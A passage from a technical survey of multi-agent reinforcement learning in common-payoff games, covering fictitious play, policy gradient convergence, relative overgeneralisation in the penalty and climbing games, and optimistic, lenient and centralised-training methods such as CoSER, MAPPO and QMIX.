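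The argument also depends on only one agent changing at a time. If the agents in the matching game are playing A and B and both switch, they still earn 0, because they are now playing B and A. Small changes reduce this problem. Suppose agent 1 plays A with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.3, which earns them 4.6 on average. The gradient of their payoff is −4 for agent 1's probability and 2 for agent 2's. With a step size of 0.01, they move to 0.56 and 0.32 and earn 4.78. With a step size of 0.2, they move to 0 and 0.7 and earn only 3, although either change alone would have raised their payoff.

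### Fictitious play settles in frequency

In fictitious play, each agent plays a best response to the frequencies of the others' past actions. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that the agents' action frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria in every common-payoff game, whatever the number of agents. The theorem also covers games whose payoffs differ between agents, as long as the agents' best responses are the same as in some common-payoff game.

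The theorem concerns how often each agent plays each action, not which joint actions they play. The two agents described earlier that mismatched in every round are consistent with it, because their frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium even though they earn nothing. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* therefore argues that this notion of convergence doesn't suit coordination games. Claus and Boutilier assume that ties are broken at random when they say that fictitious play converges, but this doesn't help those two agents, because their counts never tie.

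Convergence can also take extremely long. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed common-payoff games in which the number of rounds needed to get near an equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions. Their four-action version is small enough to follow by hand:

| | Agent 2 plays A | B | C | D |
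|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the joint action worth 7. If the agents start at the joint action worth 1, they have to pass through those worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in order, with one agent changing its action each time. An agent changes only when the new action would have earned more over the whole history, so each stage has to last long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. If the agents keep their current action in a tie, they spend 28 rounds at 4, 141 at 5 and 846 at 6, and first earn 7 in round 1,026. In the six-action version, they first earn the highest payoff, 11, after about 4.7 million rounds.

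The agents know the payoff table from the start, so the delay comes entirely from how they predict each other. The game is an artificial worst case, but Panageas and colleagues proved that changing the tie-breaking rule or starting from a random point does not avoid the delay.

### Policy gradient in games with many states

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends potential functions to stochastic games. In a Markov potential game, if one agent changes its policy, its expected return from every state changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Every common-payoff stochastic game is a Markov potential game.

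A game can fail to qualify even if the agents have no conflict within any single state. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. Agent 1 receives 2 per step in the first state and agent 2 receives 2 per step in the second, whatever they do. The game stays in its current state if their actions match and moves to the other state if they don't. The agent receiving the reward therefore wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, so the agents are playing matching pennies to determine the next state. A reward that all agents share in every state rules out such conflicts.

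Leonardos and colleagues proved that agents in a Markov potential game reach an approximate equilibrium if each one simply follows the gradient of its own return. The argument has three steps:

1. The gradient of an agent's return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of the potential. The agents' separate, simultaneous updates therefore add up to a single gradient step on the potential.
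2. If the step size is small enough, every step raises the potential unless the gradient is almost zero. The potential has an upper limit, so the agents must eventually come close to a point where no small policy change would raise it.
3. With the other policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In such a process, a policy that no small change can improve is already optimal, so the agents are close to a Nash equilibrium.

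The third step applies to each agent separately, not to the team. Changing several policies at once might still raise the payoff considerably, and Leonardos and colleagues point out that the agents may not reach the highest potential. In the matching game, if agent 1 starts by playing A with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.4, exact gradient steps bring both probabilities to one half. This is the mixed equilibrium, where the expected payoff is 5. Almost any other starting point leads to a match, but many lead to a match on B even if its payoff is lower.

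Later work studied how quickly the agents approach an equilibrium. The usual measure is the Nash gap ε, the most that any one agent could gain by changing only its own policy. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed the explicit dependence on the number of states from the bound on convergence speed, and also analysed agents that use function approximation, as neural networks do. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's value. The fastest results in both papers assume exact gradients or values.

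In practice, agents have only samples. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) analyses agents that see the state and their own costs, but not each other's actions. In the most demanding setting, each agent gets one cost sample per step, updates its policy only for the current state, and can never reset the game. The table compares how much the bounds on learning time grow when the target gap is halved, ignoring logarithmic factors.

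| Analysis | Information for each update | Growth in learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Exact values | 2 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | 4 times |
| Etesami, policies fixed during sampling | Samples of own costs | 16 times |
| Ding and colleagues | Samples, with function approximation | 32 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled gradients | 64 times |
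| Etesami, fully online | One cost sample per step | About 181 times |

These are upper bounds for different settings, so they can't be used to rank the algorithms. Etesami's bounds also include terms that don't shrink with time, such as one that depends on how much a single agent's action can affect the next state. Sun and colleagues' rate applies only after an initial period, and only if the best action stays better than the second-best by some minimum amount. It also becomes very slow if an agent's best actions have tiny probabilities, because the agents can then be far from an equilibrium and still barely change their policies.

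The results also differ in what converges. Leonardos and colleagues show only that the agents come close to an equilibrium at some point during training, while Etesami, like Sun and colleagues, bounds the average gap over time. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the policies converge to an equilibrium if the step size is small enough, but gives no convergence rate. None of these theorems guarantees that the equilibrium is optimal.

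### Why games in general lack such a guarantee

Without a shared payoff or some other special structure, even the second kind of convergence is hard to guarantee. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies uncoupled learning rules, in which an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs. These adjustments may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on everyone's current policy, which is more information than most learners have. The paper proves that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to a stable Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

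One example has three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 wants to choose differently from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. In the only equilibrium, every agent chooses each action with probability one half. Suppose agent 1 instead chooses one action with probability 0.51 while the others remain at one half. To return to the equilibrium, agent 1 would have to move back to one half.

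But a slight change to agent 3's payoffs produces another game whose only equilibrium is this point, with agent 1 at 0.51. A rule that converges in both games must keep agent 1 at 0.51 in the second. Agent 1's payoffs and everyone's policies are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep it there in the first. The same reasoning applies to the other two agents, so no agent corrects its own deviation. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the first game's equilibrium therefore can't be stable.

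This argument requires a game in which agent 3's payoffs change but agent 1's don't, which is impossible if all agents share one payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in special families of games, such as two-player potential games, an agent's own payoffs also carry information about the other's. Independent policy gradient doesn't depend on other agents' payoffs either, but with a shared payoff, all the agents perform gradient ascent on the same function.

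Random experimentation gets around part of the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled agents can reach a pure equilibrium, if one exists, while remembering only the last two rounds. For example, an agent could repeat its action if the same joint action has occurred twice in a row and its own action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once the agents play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there, and until then they always have some chance of finding one. This is essentially a random search, and it stops at a poor equilibrium as readily as at an optimal one.

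### Independent and joint-action learners compared

Claus and Boutilier's 1998 experiments compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which track their partner's actions as well as their own. Neither kind knew the payoffs in advance. Both used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses action a with probability

e^(Q(a)/T) / (sum over all actions b of e^(Q(b)/T))

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. If two actions have values of 6 and 4, the agent chooses the better one 53% of the time at T = 16, 73% at T = 2, and 98% at T = 0.5. Claus and Boutilier lowered the temperature over time, so the agents explored less and less.

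In the matching game, both kinds of learner coordinated within 50 rounds, averaged over 100 trials. Independent learners settled on A in about half the trials and on B in the rest. Early random differences made one action look slightly better, so the agents chose it more often, which made it better still for their partners. Joint-action learners were only somewhat faster, although they could see their partner's actions and had learned the whole payoff table.

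Joint-action learners gained so little because they used this information only to estimate the value of their own actions, not to work out which joint action the two agents should aim for. Suppose a joint-action learner knows that the payoff is 10 when both agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and its partner has played A in 55% of rounds. It calculates values of 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. An independent learner that had tried both actions against the same partner would have estimated about the same values from its rewards. Both agents then choose by the same rule. The joint-action learner's values tended to be slightly further apart, which made it favour the better action a little more.

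### The convergence theorem

Claus and Boutilier's theorem says that both kinds of learner eventually play a pure equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. It applies to repeated common-payoff games and has four conditions:

- The learning rates shrink in the way that single-agent Q-learning requires.
- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- Each agent always gives each of its actions a positive probability.
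- The probability that an agent takes an action other than the one it currently considers best approaches zero.

The second condition also comes from single-agent Q-learning. The third rules out fixed exploration patterns, which might keep the agents' actions correlated, as in the example where they mismatched forever. The fourth makes the agents eventually play best responses to what they have learned.

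Claus and Boutilier argue informally for the theorem. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, at least one has a better action available. It keeps trying that action, mostly while the others aren't exploring, and eventually learns that the action is better. After it switches, another agent may have a better response, but each switch raises the shared payoff, so the sequence ends at an equilibrium. If the agents are already at an equilibrium, they leave only after many exploratory moves close together, and such a run becomes less likely over time.

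The conditions allow agents to keep deviating alone forever but eventually stop deviating together. Suppose two agents each explore independently with probability 1/t in round t. Each agent explores infinitely often, but both explore in the same round with probability 1/t², which happens only about 1.6 times on average over an infinite game. The agents can therefore keep finding improvements that require only one of them to change, but will almost certainly miss an improvement that requires both to change at once.

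The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes. Claus and Boutilier warn that it may have little practical value in complicated games, because each step towards an equilibrium can take longer than the last. The agents explore less, their learning rates shrink, and joint-action learners need more and more evidence to overturn their beliefs.

### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier used two larger games to test whether the learners reach an optimal equilibrium. The first is the penalty game, in which k is zero or negative:

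| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | k | 0 | 10 |

The pure equilibria are both playing A, both playing C, and both playing B. The first two are optimal. Early in learning, when agent 2 still chooses almost at random, agent 1's actions earn on average

A or C: (10 + 0 + k)/3

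B: (0 + 2 + 0)/3

B therefore looks best when 10 + k is less than 2, or k is below −8. With k = −100, A and C average −30 and B averages 0.67. Agent 2 faces the same averages, so both agents move towards B, which makes B the best response for each.

The threshold of −8 applies only if the partner chooses uniformly. If agent 2 plays A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, A earns 5 + k/4 and B earns 0.5, so A is better when k is above −18. Because early exploration is random, the agents sometimes reach an optimal equilibrium even with a large penalty. In 100 trials for each penalty, Claus and Boutilier found that this became less likely as the penalty grew. Their published results are for joint-action learners, but they report the same general pattern for independent learners.

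Joint-action learners can get stuck playing B even after learning that two other joint actions pay 10. An agent that believes its partner will play B expects a payoff of 2 from B and 0 from any other action. Neither agent then has a reason to switch away from B alone, even though both may have correct value tables and correct beliefs about each other.

### The climbing game

In the climbing game, the agents reach their final equilibrium in several steps, as in the game of Panageas and colleagues, but they don't reach the best payoff:

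| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both to play A. Against a partner that chooses at random, however, the actions have these average values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For agent 1** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
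| **For agent 2** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

C is the only action with a positive average payoff for either agent, so both start by playing C and earn 5. This pair of actions is not an equilibrium. While agent 1 keeps playing C, agent 2 discovers that B would give them both 6, and switches. Agent 1 then does better by playing B too, which earns them both 7.

The climb ends at 7, with both agents playing B. If either agent alone switches to A, both receive −30, and if either alone switches to C, both receive 6 or 0, depending on which agent switches. To get from 7 to 11, both agents would have to switch to A at the same time and keep playing it long enough to learn that it gives a higher payoff. Even if agent 1 knew the payoff table and expected its partner to play only A or B, A would be its best response only if it thought its partner was at least 77% likely to play A.

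In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, this sequence took many hundreds of rounds, partly because joint-action learners never discard old observations. Suppose agent 1 has the correct payoff table and has seen agent 2 play C 300 times before agent 2 switches to B. When agent 2 plays B, agent 1 would earn 7 from B and 6 from its current action, C. When agent 2 plays C, agent 1 would earn 0 from B and 5 from C. Agent 1 therefore switches to B only after it has seen agent 2 play B more than 5 × 300 = 1,500 times. In early tests, Claus and Boutilier found it useful to base beliefs on only the most recent rounds. This helps the agents reach a payoff of 7 sooner, but doesn't help them reach 11.

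### Relative overgeneralisation

In both games, an agent avoids its part of the best joint action because that action gives a low payoff with the partner's other actions. It prefers an action that gives a tolerable payoff with many of the partner's actions. Researchers call this preference relative overgeneralisation. The agent judges an action by its average payoff over everything the partner does, when it should consider the payoff the action could give with the right partner action.

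The climbing game has only one optimal joint action, which a central planner could easily pick, so the agents don't face the matching game's problem of choosing between two equally good equilibria. More data doesn't help, because the average value of A against a random partner really is −6.33. A learner that estimates this value more accurately only becomes more certain that it should avoid A.

The problem also affects policy gradient methods. If both agents in the climbing game start with equal probabilities for all three actions, each agent's gradient raises the probability of C and lowers that of A. By the time their policies are no longer random, they rarely play A together. Garrido-Merchán describes a related tendency of noisy independent learners to select a risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the highest payoff.

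Agents can avoid some of these failures by exploring more optimistically, for example by valuing an action by its best possible outcome. Claus and Boutilier noted that joint-action learners have the information to do this, whereas independent learners observe only that an action's rewards vary.

### When chance misleads the learners

Agents can also end up at a poor equilibrium when the average values favour the best one. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, traced such failures to the particular joint actions that the agents happen to sample. They illustrate this with a game in which the agents' payoffs differ but both agree on the best outcome (agent 1's payoff comes first):

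| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 12, 12 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose at random, A earns each of them 6 on average and B earns 4, so both should learn to play A. But suppose that over four rounds agent 1 plays A, B, A, B and agent 2 plays B, A, B, A. Each agent then sees A earn 0 twice and B earn 6 twice, and becomes more likely to play B. If this continues, they end up earning 2 each.

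Each agent played both actions equally often, so its own sample is not unusual, but the agents never played A together or B together. Two agents that choose at random have a 1 in 16 chance of never matching in four rounds. Corrado and Hanna call this deviation in the combinations of actions joint sampling error. It shrinks as the agents collect more data between updates, but an early mistake can change the policies that generate the later data.

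Having each agent use its own actions equally often doesn't solve the problem and can make it permanent. Suppose agent 1 first plays A and agent 2 plays B. If each then chooses whichever action it has used less, they play B and A, then A and B again, and never match.

Corrado and Hanna's method, CoSER, therefore uses a central policy to choose the agents' actions while they collect training data. The central policy raises the probability of joint actions that have occurred less often than the agents' current policies would predict. The agents train their separate policies on this data, then use them to act independently.

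The experiments combined CoSER with MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient method that gives a central critic access to all agents' observations during training, and each used 100 training runs. Compared with ordinary sampling, CoSER raised the final success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a task where two agents push a boulder together, and 10 in level-based foraging. A version that corrected each agent's actions separately helped slightly in foraging, made no difference in the boulder task, and lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world.

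These gains don't show that CoSER overcomes relative overgeneralisation, because Corrado and Hanna first changed several of the games so that the average values favoured cooperation. In the penalty game, they set k to −7, just above the threshold of −8, so A and C average 1 against a random partner, compared with 0.67 for B. They also reduced the penalty for a failed attempt to cooperate from 0.1 to 0.015 in foraging and to 0.02 in the boulder task. With the original penalties, a perfectly balanced sample would only have made the agents' estimates more accurate, and those estimates would still have favoured not cooperating.

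With these changes, CoSER was the only method that consistently reached the optimum in the penalty game, the climbing game and the three hardest of 21 two-action games. In the other 18 two-action games, ordinary sampling succeeded at least 95% of the time. CoSER becomes harder to use as the team grows, because the central policy needs a probability for every joint action. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, but ten agents have nearly ten million.

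## Ways of leading learners to the best joint outcome

Learners in a common-payoff game often avoid their part of the best joint action because it yields low rewards while their partners are still exploring. One family of remedies has each agent, when estimating an action's value, give more weight to the rewards it yields when the partners do their part. The other lets agents share information during training and act separately only afterwards.

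### Valuing an action by its best result

In the climbing game, C has a higher average payoff than A for agent 1 when agent 2 chooses at random. If agent 1 instead ranks actions by the highest payoff each could give, A comes first with 11, followed by B with 7 and C with 6. A also has the highest possible payoff for agent 2, so two agents that rank actions this way both play A and earn 11.

In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller turned this idea into distributed Q-learning, a method for independent learners. As Matignon and colleagues describe it, each agent follows two rules:

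1. It raises the value of an action when the action does better than expected, and otherwise leaves the value alone: Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) }
2. It changes its policy in a state only when its current action no longer has the highest value there.

The first rule treats every lower-than-expected reward as the result of a partner's exploration. The rule works only if the initial values are low. If an agent in the climbing game started with a value of 20 for every action, no payoff in the game would ever change its table.

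The second rule is for games with several optimal joint actions. Suppose two agents in the matching game start with values of 0, and agent 1's policy is A and agent 2's is B. They earn nothing until exploration makes them choose the same action, say A. Both then raise A's value to 10, and agent 2 switches to A because B no longer has the highest value. If they later play B together, B's value also rises to 10 in both tables, but neither agent changes its policy because A is still tied for the highest value. The agents can coordinate without seeing each other's actions because they receive the same reward at the same time.

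Lauer and Riedmiller proved that their method finds an optimal joint policy in common-payoff stochastic games without randomness. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, it succeeded in all 500 trials of the climbing game and all 500 of the penalty game with k = −100. Ordinary Q-learning with a carefully tuned exploration schedule succeeded in 16% of trials of the climbing game and 97% of trials of the penalty game.

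### Random rewards mislead an optimistic learner

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 7 and another gives 10 or −10 with equal probability. The second action's average reward is 0, but distributed Q-learning raises its estimated value to 10 the first time the agent receives 10, and never lowers it. The agent then prefers the second action to the first. The chance of this happening within five tries of the second action is 97%.

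Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, lowers values too, but more slowly than it raises them. Let δ be the difference between the new result and the old estimate, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ if δ ≥ 0

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + βδ if δ < 0

where β is smaller than α. If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning, and if β is 0, the agent never lowers a value.

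With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the gamble's value settles around 8.2, where a win raises it as much as a loss lowers it, so the agent prefers the gamble to a certain 7. It would value the gamble below 7 only if β were more than about 18% of α. But in the climbing game, agent 1 values A above C against a random partner only if β is less than about 14% of α, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions. In practice, agents also explore less over time, which makes mismatches with a partner rarer but leaves the randomness of the environment unchanged.

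A lenient learner becomes less optimistic as it gains experience. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) argue that an agent should ignore most low rewards early on, when its partners are choosing badly, and fewer of them later. They tested this with an evolutionary algorithm in which two agents each had 1,024 actions. The payoffs formed a broad peak with a maximum of 950 and a narrow one with a maximum of 1,050. The algorithm tried each candidate action with several of the partner's actions and counted only the best result.

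With one partner action per candidate, the agents averaged 960, close to the top of the lower peak. The best fixed number of partner actions was nine, which gave an average of 1,042. Using ten in the first five rounds and two in later rounds gave 1,047 for the same total number of trials.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, built the idea into Q-learning. Each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent takes that action. The agent always learns from a result that is at least as good as its estimate. It learns from a worse one with probability

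1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how long the lenience lasts. With θ = 1, the agent at first accepts only 2% of bad results. After it has taken the action 500 times, it accepts 22%, and after 1,000 times, 95%. By then, it is almost an ordinary Q-learner.

Wei and Luke compared several algorithms on twelve games, with 10,000 runs each. The table shows how often the agents learned the best joint action in three versions of the climbing game, and in a game where a random next state made the best joint action look bad. In the second version of the climbing game, the payoff when both agents play B is randomly 14 or 0 instead of always 7.

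| Learner | No random payoffs | One random payoff | All payoffs random | Random next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% | 53% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% | 23% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 75% | 26% | 27% |
| Lenient learning | 100% | 99% | 90% | 73% |

In the last game, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning did worse than ordinary Q-learning, so constant optimism can be worse than none. Lenient learning did best overall, but Wei and Luke tuned every algorithm separately for each game. The best θ they found was 10 million for the climbing game without randomness, 1,000 with one random payoff and 10 with all payoffs random. A designer who doesn't know how random the environment is would have to find a suitable θ by trial and error.

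Another approach estimates the randomness during learning. Recursive FMQ ("frequency maximum Q-value"), by Matignon and colleagues, tracks the average and highest reward for each action, and how often the action yields its highest reward. The more often it does, the closer the action's value is to that reward. The method succeeded in every trial of the climbing game with one random payoff and in 58% of trials with all payoffs random. It works only in games with a single state.

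### Optimism for agents that see the joint action

A joint-action learner can look up how much an action would yield if its partner chose well, instead of inferring this from its own rewards. Claus and Boutilier proposed three ways to use this information when exploring, all based on MaxQ(aᵢ), the highest estimated payoff of any joint action that includes the agent's action aᵢ.

- **Optimistic exploration** uses MaxQ(aᵢ) as the action's value.
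- **Weighted optimistic exploration** multiplies MaxQ(aᵢ) by the estimated probability that the partner will choose the matching action.
- **Combined exploration** uses ρ · MaxQ(aᵢ) + (1 − ρ) · EV(aᵢ), where EV is the ordinary expected payoff and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the penalty k in the penalty game is −10, and the partner has played A 25% of the time, B 55% and C 20%. With ρ = ½, a learner that knows the payoffs assigns these values:

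| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected payoff | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted optimistic | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Combined | 5.25 | 1.55 | 4.75 |

B has the highest ordinary value, but choosing it leads to the poor equilibrium. A and C tie for the highest optimistic value, even though the partner plays A more often. The other two methods rank A highest.

In a test with this penalty, ordinary exploration sometimes led to a payoff of 10 and sometimes to 2. Optimistic exploration did poorly because the agents couldn't agree on A or C. Weighted and combined exploration always reached an optimal equilibrium, and the combined method received fewer penalties. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary and proved no guarantee for the methods.

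Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm supplied a guarantee in 2002. Their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, converges to an optimal equilibrium in any common-payoff stochastic game, even if the rewards are random. In each state, an agent does the following:

1. It estimates the value of every joint action from experience.
2. It replaces these values with a simpler table that contains 1 for every joint action whose estimated value is close to the best, and 0 for the rest. The margin for "close" shrinks over time, but more slowly than the estimation errors.
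3. It draws a random sample of recent joint actions and plays a best response to that sample in the simpler table. If the sample suggests that the others have settled on one of the optimal joint actions, the agent plays its own part in it.

In the climbing game, the simpler table eventually contains a single 1, for both agents playing A, so the penalties of −30 no longer discourage either agent from playing A. The table for the penalty game has two 1s, so the agents can mismatch, but the random samples prevent them from doing so forever in a fixed pattern. Once they have repeated one optimal joint action often enough, they stay with it.

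The guarantee requires every agent to see the state and the joint action, use the same algorithm, and keep trying all joint actions. It also holds only in the limit. The table needs an entry for every joint action, so the method suits small teams. Wei and Luke consider convergence to the optimum less interesting for joint-action learners than for independent learners, which have much less information.

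### Optimism as risk-seeking

Most optimistic update rules began as heuristics. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from the theory of risk instead. An investor who avoids risk gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and one who seeks risk gives extra weight to good ones. For a single action with several possible payoffs, a risk-seeking value is

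(1/κ) × log [ average of e^(κ × payoff) ]

As κ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. As κ grows, it approaches the highest payoff.

With κ = 0.2 and a partner that chooses at random, agent 1 in the climbing game values A at 6.0 and C at 4.3, so it prefers A. It values the gamble between 10 and −10 at 6.6, less than a certain 7. This rule therefore passes both tests, which no fixed pair of hysteretic learning rates could do. It succeeds because a penalty of −30 lowers the value hardly more than one of −10 would, whereas hysteretic learning subtracts in proportion to the penalty. The designer still has to choose κ well, because agent 1 prefers C at 0.1 and the gamble at 0.3.

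Zhang, Li and colleagues show that this value is also the most reward the team could get by shifting its joint policy towards better actions, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. In their full theory, the optimism applies only to the agents' choices, and the value still averages over random changes of state. Their rule for decentralised learners assumes that state changes are deterministic, because a learner that sees only its own actions cannot distinguish its partner's choices from chance.

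In the first experiment, which used exact values, two agents each moved around a ring of four positions, and the best pair of positions had penalties of −10 next to it. Ordinary learners settled on a safer but worse pair, while the risk-seeking learners mostly reached the best one. In the second experiment, two agents learned from samples to balance a ball on a table that they tilted together. With the best of three values of κ, the risk-seeking method averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so the 1.3-point lead over hysteretic Q-learning is weak evidence that the risk-seeking method is better.

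### Training together and acting separately

A designer who trains the whole team can give the learning process information that the agents won't have later. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. One way to do it is with a central critic, as in MADDPG, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues published in 2017:

1. During training, the system records every agent's observations and actions.
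2. A neural network, the critic, takes all of them as input and estimates the return. Training corrects this estimate in much the same way as in Q-learning.
3. Each agent has its own policy network, which receives only that agent's observations. Training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
4. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each agent acts with its own policy.

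The critic removes much of the non-stationarity. In the matching game, its value for both agents playing A stays at 10, whatever their policies. In longer games, the critic's estimates of later rewards still depend on the agents' changing policies, but the training process has access to those policies.

MAPPO, which Chao Yu and colleagues published in 2021, uses a critic that estimates the value of the current situation instead of the value of each joint action. If the return after an action is higher than this estimate, training makes the action more likely. MAPPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, so that the agents don't adapt too abruptly.

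A central critic doesn't prevent relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game, the critic can learn that A is worth 11 if both agents play it, but agent 1's policy gradient averages the critic's values over agent 2's current policy. Early in training, this average equals an independent learner's estimate, so agent 1 still learns to avoid A.

The other common method is value factorisation, which splits the team's value into a part for each agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best-known example, QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018. It works as follows:

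1. Each agent's network estimates values for that agent's actions from its own history.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team. Its weights depend on the full state but can't be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.
3. Training compares the team's value with the shared reward and the estimated value of the next state, then adjusts all the networks to reduce the error.
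4. When the agents act, each one takes the action with its own highest value. The non-negative weights ensure that these actions together have the highest team value.

Ten agents with five actions each can therefore find the best of nearly ten million joint actions by comparing only five values each. The price is that the mixing network cannot represent every payoff table. It requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use this game to show the problem:

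| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is the best choice if the other agent also chooses A, but the worst if the other agent chooses B or C. QMIX estimated a value of −7.76 for every joint action that includes A, close to the average payoff of −8 for those joint actions, and about 0 for the rest. The agents therefore avoided A and earned 0 instead of the 8 they would have earned by both choosing it.

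Researchers usually attribute this failure to the mixing network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that sampling also contributes, because each joint action influences training in proportion to how often the agents try it. If both agents explore at random, they try the best joint action in only one round out of nine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give each agent an extra network, used only to guide exploration, whose values only rise, as in distributed Q-learning. They report higher returns and win rates than with QMIX alone in matrix games, a pursuit game and StarCraft battles. With random rewards, the extra network may overvalue a gamble, but this affects only exploration, because the agent otherwise acts on the ordinary values.

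These older methods were still standard starting points in 2025. Corrado and Hanna added their central sampling policy to MAPPO. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built on QMIX and its simpler predecessor VDN, which adds up the agents' values.

Trained agents still don't see one another's current actions or private observations when they act. Their policies may work well together because the agents trained together, but replacing an agent can make them work less well.

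### A game in which the agents must choose differently

Suppose two agents receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If agent 1 plays A with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the expected payoff is

V = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The gradient is 1 − 2q for agent 1 and 1 − 2p for agent 2. If the probabilities p and q are both one half, both gradients are zero and the agents earn 0.5. A critic with the exact payoff table doesn't help, because the true gradients are zero at this point.

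Agents with separate policies rarely stay at p = q = 0.5. Moving p up by x and q down by x raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2x², so any small difference between the agents tends to grow. Random starting weights or noisy samples usually create that difference.

Designers often have all agents share one policy network so that each agent learns from the whole team's experience. If the agents also receive the same observations and have no labels to tell them apart, p must equal q. The payoff is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest at the even mixture, where it equals 0.5. Neither more training nor sampling noise can raise it further. The limit gets worse with more agents. If a team of ten earns 1 only when agents 1 to 5 all choose one action and agents 6 to 10 all choose the other, the best shared policy succeeds with probability 2 × ½¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

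Value factorisation with a shared network has the same difficulty. Two agents with the same network and the same observations calculate the same values, so if each takes the action with the highest value, they make the same choice and earn 0. Adding an agent's number to its observations removes this restriction for both kinds of method, because one network can then represent a different policy for each agent.

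With separate networks, QMIX still can't represent this payoff table exactly, because each agent's better action depends on its partner's choice. But it can approximate the table well enough to act correctly, for example with a value of 1 for agent 1 playing A and agent 2 playing B, and ⅓ for everything else. Another approximation has the same average error but values both agents playing A as highly as any other joint action. Agents that follow it may both play A and earn nothing until further training corrects the estimate.

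Optimism alone doesn't help in this game, because A and B both have a highest payoff of 1. The second rule of distributed Q-learning helps because, the first time the agents choose differently, each raises the value of the action it has just taken and keeps playing that action.

### Updating the agents one after another

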